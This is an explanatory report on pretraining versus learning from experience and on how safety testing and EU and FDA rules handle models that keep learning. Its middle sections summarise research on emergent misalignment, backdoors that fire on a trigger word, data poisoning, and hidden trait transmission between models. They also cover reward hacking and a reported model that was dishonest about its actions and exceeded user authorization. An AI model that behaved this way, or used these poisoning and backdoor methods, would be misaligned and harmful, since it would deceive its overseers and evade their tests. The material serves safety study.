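16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, and most of it concerns how the physical world behaves. LeCun also argues that errors build up when a model writes one token after another. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is 37% for a thousand tokens at an error rate of 0.1%. The formula applies only if errors are independent and never corrected. Neither is true of an agent that runs its code and fixes what fails, so I find the argument from data more persuasive than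 the one from errors.

LeCun wants models that predict an abstract description of what will happen next, without predicting every word or pixel. Meta trained one such model, V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model therefore still relied on pretraining, but with video instead of text.

| Position | What mainly teaches the model | Large offline run | Learning after release |
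|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic training as developers practise it | Text, then simulated tasks | Yes | No |
| Silver and Sutton | The agent's own actions and their effects | Sutton rejects it; the joint essay leaves room for it | Yes, continuously |
| Sutskever | The job itself, after general training | Possibly | Yes |
| LeCun | Video and other records of the physical world | Yes | Not essential |

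Several companies are built on these ideas. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, and LeCun left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence. Sutton has worked with John Carmack's Keen Technologies, which in 2025 showed a robot that learns to play Atari games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. The robot learns from experience in Sutton's sense, but on a tiny scale. None of the four companies is known to have matched a frontier language model without large-scale pretraining, so the case for replacing pretraining still depends on arguments and on results from games and mathematics.

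### Why reinforcement learning needs a good start

Without pretraining, a model would almost never produce an answer worth rewarding. Suppose the correct answer to a question is one particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. An untrained network picks tokens at random, so its chance of success is 1 in 10²⁵. At a billion attempts a second, it would take about 300 million years on average to get its first reward. If pretraining has raised the probability of each correct token to 80%, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about a third, so the model starts getting rewards almost at once.

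In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But the base model had already been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and could solve some of the problems before reinforcement learning began, so R1-Zero does not prove, as people sometimes claim, that a model can learn to reason from rewards alone.

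*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, generalizes from this. He says that pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw them out. He concedes that progress in algorithms can blur the line between the stages.

Yang Yue and colleagues found some support for this view in 2025. They gave base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a chance p on each attempt, it solves the problem at least once in k attempts with probability:

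1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1% and 256 attempts, this comes to 92%. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mostly made existing solutions more likely, and had lost a few others. Researchers at Nvidia reported a different result the same year, in a project called ProRL. After much longer training, a small model solved some problems that its base model never solved, however often it tried. So reinforcement learning may be able to add abilities, but ProRL also started from a pretrained model.

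### Bits per attempt

A reward that records only a pass or a fail carries little information, and almost none if the model nearly always fails. If p is the chance of success, the average information in the result is:

I(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A result that was easy to predict provides little information. The last column of the table gives the chance that all 16 attempts at a problem fail. When they do, the model learns nothing from that problem under the usual methods, which compare attempts with one another.

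| Chance of success | Information per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.002% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 98% |
| 0.0001% | 0.00002 bits | almost 100% |

Text gives a model a training signal at every token. The small model that Ibrahim and colleagues trained had an average loss of 2.17 nats, or about 3.1 bits, per token on the Pile. At that rate, a 1,000-token article contains around 3,100 bits that the model failed to predict. If the model learned only from whether it succeeds at a task, and it succeeded one time in a thousand, it would need about 270,000 attempts to get as many bits. If each attempt took 10,000 tokens, it would have to generate 2.7 billion tokens to match one article.

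LeCun made an early version of this argument in 2016, when he compared learning to a cake in which reinforcement learning is only the cherry. He disagrees with Sutton on this point more than most language model developers do.

The calculation explains why developers start with text, but it doesn't prove that they always must. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 from random play, without any human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It avoided the problem of rare success because, playing against itself, it won about half its games however weak it was. It learned from every position as well as from the final result. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and training taught the network to prefer the moves that the search had favoured.

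Self-play worked in Go because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who has won. Drafting a contract has no equivalent of an equally weak opponent, which an untrained network could sometimes beat. A developer can start with easy tasks and move to harder ones as the model improves, which keeps its chance of success in the range where it can learn. But an untrained network would fail even at tasks that people find trivial, such as writing a sentence that makes sense.

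Reward is only part of the information an agent receives. A command may print an error message, or a customer may explain what went wrong. In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, corrections helped much more than a verdict alone. A judge can also return detailed scores throughout a long task, as in EdgeBench. An agent that tries to predict the result of each action gets a training signal from every observation, as a language model does from every token. Silver and Sutton include this kind of prediction in their plan, so the low figures in the table are evidence against training on rare rewards more than against learning from experience in general.

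Some bits are also more useful than others. Many of the 3,100 bits in an article concern small choices of wording, and some are noise that no model could predict. One bit about whether a proof is valid may be more useful than all of them to a model that already knows how to write. This may be why reinforcement learning improves pretrained models so much while teaching them so few bits that Thinking Machines Lab could fit the changes into a rank-1 adapter. But a model that can't yet write needs a very large number of ordinary facts and habits, and text is an easy source of them.

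The cost of each attempt also matters less because a developer can keep generating attempts as long as it can pay for the computation, whereas its supply of human text is limited.

### How developers divide their computation

If practice were replacing pretraining, it should take a growing share of the computation. A few developers have disclosed enough to estimate that share:

| Model | Later training compared with pretraining | What the developer disclosed |
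|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 5% | 147,000 GPU-hours, on a base model that took about 2.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | More than 10% | Cost of all post-training |
| Olmo 3.1 | About 11% | The extra 21 days of reinforcement learning only |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | A chart that xAI showed at the launch in July 2025 |

The rows measure different things, so they can only be compared loosely. GPU-hours probably overstate reinforcement learning's share of compute, since generating attempts leaves the GPUs' arithmetic units partly idle, and xAI's chart gave no exact numbers. But the differences between rows are large enough to show that reinforcement learning has grown from a small addition into something that can use as much compute as training the base model.

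Further growth in reinforcement learning will be harder to pay for. When reinforcement learning costs 5% as much as pretraining, a developer can spend ten times as much on it and raise the total cost of training by only 43%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Part of the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 therefore came from an increase that developers can't cheaply repeat.

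Companies usually keep even the total training computation of closed models secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, some of them far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He didn't say how the operations were divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The final training run is also only part of the computation a company uses, since running experiments and producing synthetic training data need computation too.

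The share of computation spent on pretraining doesn't measure how much of a model's knowledge comes from it. If a developer spent 90% of its training computation on reinforcement learning, pretraining with the other 10% could still supply nearly all the facts the model knows and make it capable enough to earn rewards. Learning from experience would replace pretraining only if developers could skip pretraining and still get a comparable model.

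### Two curves from 2026

Silver and Sutton's argument would be stronger if pretraining had stopped improving, and for a time it seemed to have. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from late 2024, describes press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed by their latest large training runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a poor reception in February 2025, and its successor, GPT-5, used less computation for pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributed this to two temporary causes, which were that companies didn't have enough GPUs for another hundredfold increase in computation and that researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same computation.

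The companies themselves supplied better evidence in late 2026. On November 22, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of its codebase that it had kept out of training. Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It therefore shows changes in the base models separately from anything developers do to them afterwards.

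The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then hardly moved for most of three years. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. If the losses are measured using natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

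Anthropic's curve is also steeper in 2026. By 机器之心's figures, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or about 0.043 a year. The comparison slightly favors the recent period, because the last model hadn't been released.

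The same data show how much reinforcement learning can do with almost no change in the loss. Anthropic compared the losses with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scores below appear in 机器之心, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives matching figures for the earlier models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
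|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses aren't comparable because they use different test data, but the pattern is clear within each company. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and it beat GPT-4.5, which had a better base. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz likewise reads OpenAI's curve as showing that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. This fits Epoch AI's *AI capabilities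 progress has sped up*, where the best score on the index starts to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

For about two years, developers got most of their gains from training after pretraining. Extrapolating from that in 2025, one could reasonably have expected pretraining to become much less important. The fall in loss since then makes that much less likely. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that helped with the research.

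There are reasons to be careful with the curves. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the held-out dataset is small. Anthropic's separate curve makes an artefact less likely, because both companies would have had to make a similar mistake. The test set is also code from one company, and a model trained on more code will predict code better but may not have improved as much at anything else. Microsoft has tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, with the same tokenization, and reports a loss of 0.819. Companies can therefore be compared directly when they share a test, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers warn against taking a low score as proof of accuracy.

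It's also unclear how much a lower loss improves a model's abilities. OpenAI reports that its models began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76, but reinforcement learning, tools and much else had also improved by then. According to 机器之心, the independent evaluator METR found that improvement in capability scores didn't speed up nearly as much as improvement in the loss.

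The curves also don't show how much of the improvement comes from human text, because pretraining data now include material written by earlier models. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Understanding AI, reported in 2024 that Anthropic had used its unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus to write training data for a smaller model. If a developer saves an agent's successful attempts and includes them in the next pretraining run, the new model learns from experience by predicting text. Developers can also move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a limit that applied only to pretraining could lead companies to do this.

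Pretraining could therefore disappear as a separate stage while models went on learning from huge amounts of text.

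## Do safety testing and law require a model that stays fixed?

A developer that solved the technical problems of continual learning would still have to show that its model stayed safe as it changed. Developers test a particular set of weights before release, and under some laws, approval applies to a particular version of a product. Neither practice rules out a model that keeps learning, but both make it harder to change a model in unplanned ways.

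### What a test result applies to

Suppose a developer takes 3,000 requests that its model ought to refuse, chosen at random from a larger collection, and the model refuses all of them. If it failed on a share r of such requests, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰

At r = 0.1%, this is about 5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. But the inference holds only if the same model answers the next request. After an update, the old result is good evidence only if the developer has some other reason to think the update didn't change refusals.

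Liu, Lu and colleagues, who developed In-Cell Learning, argue that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of certification, not the GPU time required. A released model accumulates a benchmark report, a red-team review (in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour), customers' integration tests and sometimes an outside body's approval. These all apply to one exact set of weights, so changing the weights means repeating them. In-Cell Learning still requires this retesting, but the original weights can be recovered, which gives testers a fixed point of comparison.

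They give no figures for the cost of certification, so their claim is plausible but unproven. It fits a hospital better than a baker who wants help ordering flour. Their measurements do show why repeating the tests is hard. They replaced a model's file with a newly rounded one five times, and its average score on four standard tests fell by about 0.8 points. The decline was distinguishable from noise only across all five replacements. Replacing 1.2% of the stored codes also did as much damage as replacing 34.6%, so a developer can't safely use the share of the file that changed to decide how much to test.

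Another problem, raised by Epoch AI, is that a model that can learn unfamiliar tasks might have no dangerous ability at release and acquire one later. Fixed weights don't remove this risk, because a model can still learn through notes and context, the only ways the agents in Epoch's board-game test could learn. To find such abilities before release, testers would have to let the model practise, and they can't have it practise everything its users might ask for.

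Tests of a fixed model can also miss problems that ordinary use reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests missed and that appeared when employees used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited use. It could at least run the new tests on the model that had failed. If that model had kept learning, OpenAI would have needed a saved copy from the time of each failure.

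### How a small update can have wide effects

Retesting a model after an update can take a lot of work, because even an update about programming can affect much more than programming. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful advice, praise Nazi ideology and assert that AI should enslave people in answer to questions unrelated to code.

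Researchers first reported this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in 2025. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original gave none. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect. When users in the training examples gave a reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching, similar misalignment didn't appear. The researchers therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content.

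Other teams have found the same thing with different data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty reduced that share only to 21–24%.

A developer can't rely on stopping training early to avoid misalignment. Betley and colleagues tested checkpoints of a Qwen model every ten steps and found that it began to learn the coding task before misalignment became measurable, at around step 40. Task performance and misalignment then both kept rising. The researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request, and such a model would pass any test that didn't include that word.

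*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, because it suggests that some of the harm from fine-tuning can be predicted in advance. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers recorded how the base model represented the training examples and 822 test prompts, and measured each prompt's distance from the average training example. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to nearer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A developer could use these distances to choose which tests to repeat first. The relationship is probably weaker for a single prompt than this figure suggests, because each data point averages up to 20 prompts and the correlation comes from the network layer that gave the best result.

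Earlier researchers had found what looked like a common direction of misalignment inside fine-tuned models, which a developer could remove. But when Li and colleagues identified that direction in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. A fix that works after one update may therefore do harm after another.

All these experiments used training data deliberately filled with bad answers, whereas most of what a model would learn from ordinary customers is harmless. But live training can reward a model for exploiting loopholes (reward hacking), as Cursor discovered with Composer, and Betley and colleagues cite other work in which reward hacking led to emergent misalignment.

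Further training can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that this happened, to a lesser degree, even with ordinary datasets that contained nothing harmful. This failure is separate from emergent misalignment. In Betley and colleagues' comparison, models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. Models trained on insecure code did, but they typically still refused harmful requests, so a developer who repeated only the refusal tests would have missed the problem.

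OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what the user had authorized. OpenAI could cancel the release because it had a finished candidate to compare with the previous model, and nobody outside the company was relying on the new one yet.

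### Poisoned data and personal data

A model that learns from its users is trained on data from strangers, some of whom may want to damage it. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour during pretraining, in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number needed hardly depended on the amount of clean data. The behaviour was only to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, so the result may not extend to more harmful behaviours. Still, it suggests that a developer can't rely on a large volume of clean data to dilute a few poisoned documents.

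Filtering the records may not stop one model from passing misalignment to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers used a version of GPT-4.1 made misaligned by training on insecure code to generate sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence that contained a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. The effect depends on the two models starting from the same or very similar weights, so it is less of a concern for data from a rival's model. Copies of one model that learn from each other's work would meet this condition.

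Personal data raises the opposite difficulty, because the developer needs to remove something the model has learned. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. It is harder to remove what a model has learned from that data once it is in shared weights than to delete a saved note.

The surest remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the data arrived and repeat all later training without it. If the model learned a customer's address on day 10 and the deletion request came on day 100, the developer would have to redo 90 days of updates. Approximate methods instead train the model to suppress the unwanted knowledge, but may not remove it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models treated this way kept about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and that compressing their weights to four bits raised this to 83%.

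Deletion is simpler when what the model learned is stored in a separate adapter or an In-Cell Learning update file. But once an operator rounds the updated weights into a new base file, deleting the old update no longer removes what the model learned. To undo the learning, the operator has to keep the earlier base file and rebuild from it.

### What European law asks

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a model's weights to stay fixed. For AI systems in high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

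A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, makes an exception for systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market". Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's page on *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered them.

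A company could therefore plan to retrain its hiring system every month on recent applications, within stated limits on accuracy and on differences between groups of applicants. If it assessed that plan at the start, the monthly updates wouldn't need new assessments. A plan to let the system learn whatever proves useful probably wouldn't qualify, because nobody could describe in advance how the system would perform.

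Article 15 requires the provider of a system that keeps learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. Suppose the hiring system ranks applicants from one university too low, so the company hires few of them. If the system then learns from the people the company hired, its new training data will contain little evidence of the mistake. The article also requires suitable measures against data poisoning.

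Providers of hiring systems carry out a new assessment themselves, while many medical devices need approval from an independent body, so the burden of an unplanned change varies considerably. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, examines both kinds of system as test cases for what counts as a substantial modification. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

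General-purpose models such as GPT or Claude come under separate rules, and the Commission published guidelines for them in July 2025. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original developer does to a model after its large pretraining run, before or after release, is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. Continued training therefore doesn't restart the legal process for Anthropic or OpenAI, but if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must keep assessing and reducing that risk.

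According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then mostly concern the modification. If the company can't find out the original figure, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fallback thresholds of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. A company that crosses the higher threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

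These thresholds are based on the amount of computation used in training, which is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so another company could train it on nearly 5 trillion more without becoming a provider. Even at a generous estimate of 500 tokens each, the 6,000 examples that made GPT-4o misaligned total 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of that allowance. The rule spares thousands of small companies that fine-tune models from paperwork, and it wasn't designed to detect dangerous updates.

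### Change control for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for software that changes after approval. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

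A predetermined change control plan must describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the modifications that still need a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

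For example, the plan for a program that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays might allow retraining every three months on images from new scanners. Before release, each new version would have to find at least 95% of the cases in a locked test set and raise no more false alarms than the approved version. If the manufacturer wanted the program to detect tumours too, it would have to apply again.

The plan works because the program has one job and the manufacturer can measure how well the program does it. No single test can do the same for a general-purpose assistant. Its developer could promise that an update wouldn't reduce its mathematics score, but after the experiments on insecure code, nobody should treat a steady mathematics score as evidence about its medical advice.

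| Rule | Later learning that needs no new approval | What triggers more |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Changes planned and assessed in advance | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
| EU, general-purpose model, original developer | All further training counts as the same model | Continuing duties to manage systemic risk, where they apply |
| EU, general-purpose model, another company | Training up to a third of the original computation | Going over that threshold |
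| FDA, device with an authorized plan | Changes inside the plan | A significant change outside it |

All of these rules allow a model to keep learning. Providers can make changes within limits they state beforehand, but other changes require further assessments and documents, which cause delay. In practice, this would rule out a high-risk system that changed unpredictably after every conversation, since no company could repeat a conformity assessment several times an hour. Most everyday uses of a chatbot need no such approval, so these laws don't explain why the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude have fixed weights.

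### Approving a process instead of a file

The EU exception and the FDA's plans suggest a broader answer to the certification argument. An authority, or the developer's own safety team, could approve the process that produces updates, then allow each update that stays within set limits and passes automatic tests. The developer would keep earlier versions so that it could undo an update. Cursor's loop already works similarly, testing each new checkpoint for lost abilities before releasing it.

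The limits would have to apply to the model's behaviour, because limits on the weights are easier to enforce but aren't enough. In one experiment by Liu, Lu and colleagues, training went badly wrong, and they then forced every weight back inside its permitted range. The model remained useless, with a perplexity of about 2 million, although a check of the stored codes would have found nothing wrong.

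The tests would also have to be more reliable than those for occasional releases. Suppose, using invented figures, that one update in 100 has a serious fault and the tests catch 95% of such faults. A developer that releases six versions a year would release a faulty one about once in 330 years. A developer that releases one every five hours, or 1,752 a year, would do so about once in 14 months. Small updates may go wrong less often than large ones, but the developer on the faster schedule needs better tests and has less time to run them.

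The assumption that the tests catch 95% of faults needs evidence. A developer could estimate the figure by deliberately damaging checkpoints, for instance with the insecure-code data, and counting how many pass the tests. It should also compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version. If every update lowers the score by a tenth of a point and the tests detect only drops of more than one point, comparison with the previous version will never reveal the decline, but comparison with the original will reveal it after about a dozen updates. Some of the test questions would need to stay secret and change regularly, because selecting hundreds of checkpoints with the same test will eventually favour those that happen to suit it.

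No finite test can rule out a hidden trigger, so the process must also control where its data come from. Rollback is limited too, because restoring old weights doesn't retrieve an email that a faulty version has sent or remove that version's output from the next version's training data. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports OpenAI's advice that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence. The number-sequence experiment suggests that such tracing is necessary, because text from a faulty version can look harmless and still pass on the fault.

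A developer might put all this into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, which would suit a model that keeps changing.

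But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case even for existing frontier systems. Researchers don't know how to state the main claim, how to quantify their confidence in the arguments, or how far evaluation results generalize. A safety case for an update process would be harder because it would have to cover models that don't exist yet. The FDA's approach shows that this is possible for a narrow product, but nobody has shown the same for a general one.

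### Safety work before release

Models also increasingly have to be safe before they are released. In 2026, several models caused security incidents while their developers were still training or testing them. A test just before release comes too late to prevent such incidents.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the training team would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. The research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and each could veto the run. If nobody responded in time to a high-priority alert during training,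 the run would pause automatically.

These are OpenAI's rules for itself, and its own executives would apply them. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's legal procedures start later, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its systemic risk assessments to models it has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally.

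OpenAI has since also proposed tying safety checks to ability. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, companies would have to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a defined capability threshold. In principle, that rule would also cover a model that crossed the threshold by learning after release, provided someone kept measuring its capabilities. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

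Developers already have to judge the safety of changing weights when they check models during training, which makes a continually learning model look less exceptional. But they do so under conditions that a deployed model wouldn't share. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access in deployment, OpenAI relies more on the alignment it has tested. A model that kept learning while it handled customers' files and accounts would have a released product's wide access, but its alignment would be as uncertain as that of a model in training.

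## How long do researchers expect the pattern to last, and how have their forecasts fared?

Few researchers have forecast the end of train-then-deploy itself. Most predict when AI will learn on the job or when someone will "solve" continual learning, but either could happen while the weights of released models stay fixed.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel wrote that he couldn't see how models would learn on the job as people do "within the next few years". He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months as his video editor, such an AI would understand his audience and preferences as well as a human editor would. He also expected a broken version to come first, because laboratories have good reason to release innovations quickly.

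Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) predicted that laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026. He thought it would be real progress, but that matching people might take another five to ten years.

Anthropic's staff were more optimistic. Transformer quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying in August 2025 that continual learning was probably "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two, though he thought AI could get most of the way without it.

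Other researchers expected a longer wait. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that fixing the weaknesses of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning, would take about a decade. A month later, Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also counted continual learning among the missing parts of general intelligence, and in 2025 he estimated that general intelligence was 5 to 10 years away.

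*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives the clearest forecast of the end of fixed weights. In the scenario's January 2027, a fictional company's best model never finishes training, because the company updates its weights every day using data that the previous day's version produced. In a comment on Patel's June essay, Kokotajlo describes a gradual route, in which the company fine-tunes the model every week, then every day, with a growing share of data from real work, and finds a more elegant method later in 2027. He gave a 50% chance that the kind of learning Patel expected by 2032 would arrive by the end of 2028.

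The prediction site Manifold has a question with more exact terms, *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* LMArena ranks models by users' votes. To count, a model must automatically store new information in its weights during or after each session and build on its earlier updates, and the feature must be open to ordinary users. Weekly fine-tuning doesn't count, nor do fast weights that reset after each conversation. Training a fresh adapter each time doesn't count either, so Google's adapters for Gemini wouldn't qualify. The probability stood at 57% in May 2026, but only 12 people had traded, using play money, so it is weak evidence of what experts think.

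| Forecast | Deadline | Feature it concerns | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025: no humanlike learning on the job for a few years, even odds by 2032 | 2032 for the even odds | Mainly fixed weights, though he judges by the result | Right so far |
| Amodei, August 2025: easier than it seems | None | Unspecified | Impossible to judge |
| Karpathy, October 2025: about a decade | About 2035 | Unspecified | Not due |
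| Sutskever, November 2025: five to 20 years | 2030 to 2045 | Fixed weights, perhaps all three | Not due |
| Douglas, late 2025: solved satisfactorily | End of 2026 | Unspecified | Depends on the reading |
| Patel, December 2025: a release under the name "continual learning" | End of 2026 | None necessarily | Depends on the reading |
| Amodei, February 2026: a good chance within a year or two | Early 2028 | Unspecified | Not due |
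| *AI 2027*: daily updates to the leading model | January 2027 | Fixed weights | Almost due, with no public sign of it |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025: 50% for humanlike learning | End of 2028 | Mainly fixed weights | Not due |
| Manifold: lasting automatic updates in a leading model | End of 2027 | Fixed weights | Open |

### The predictions for 2026

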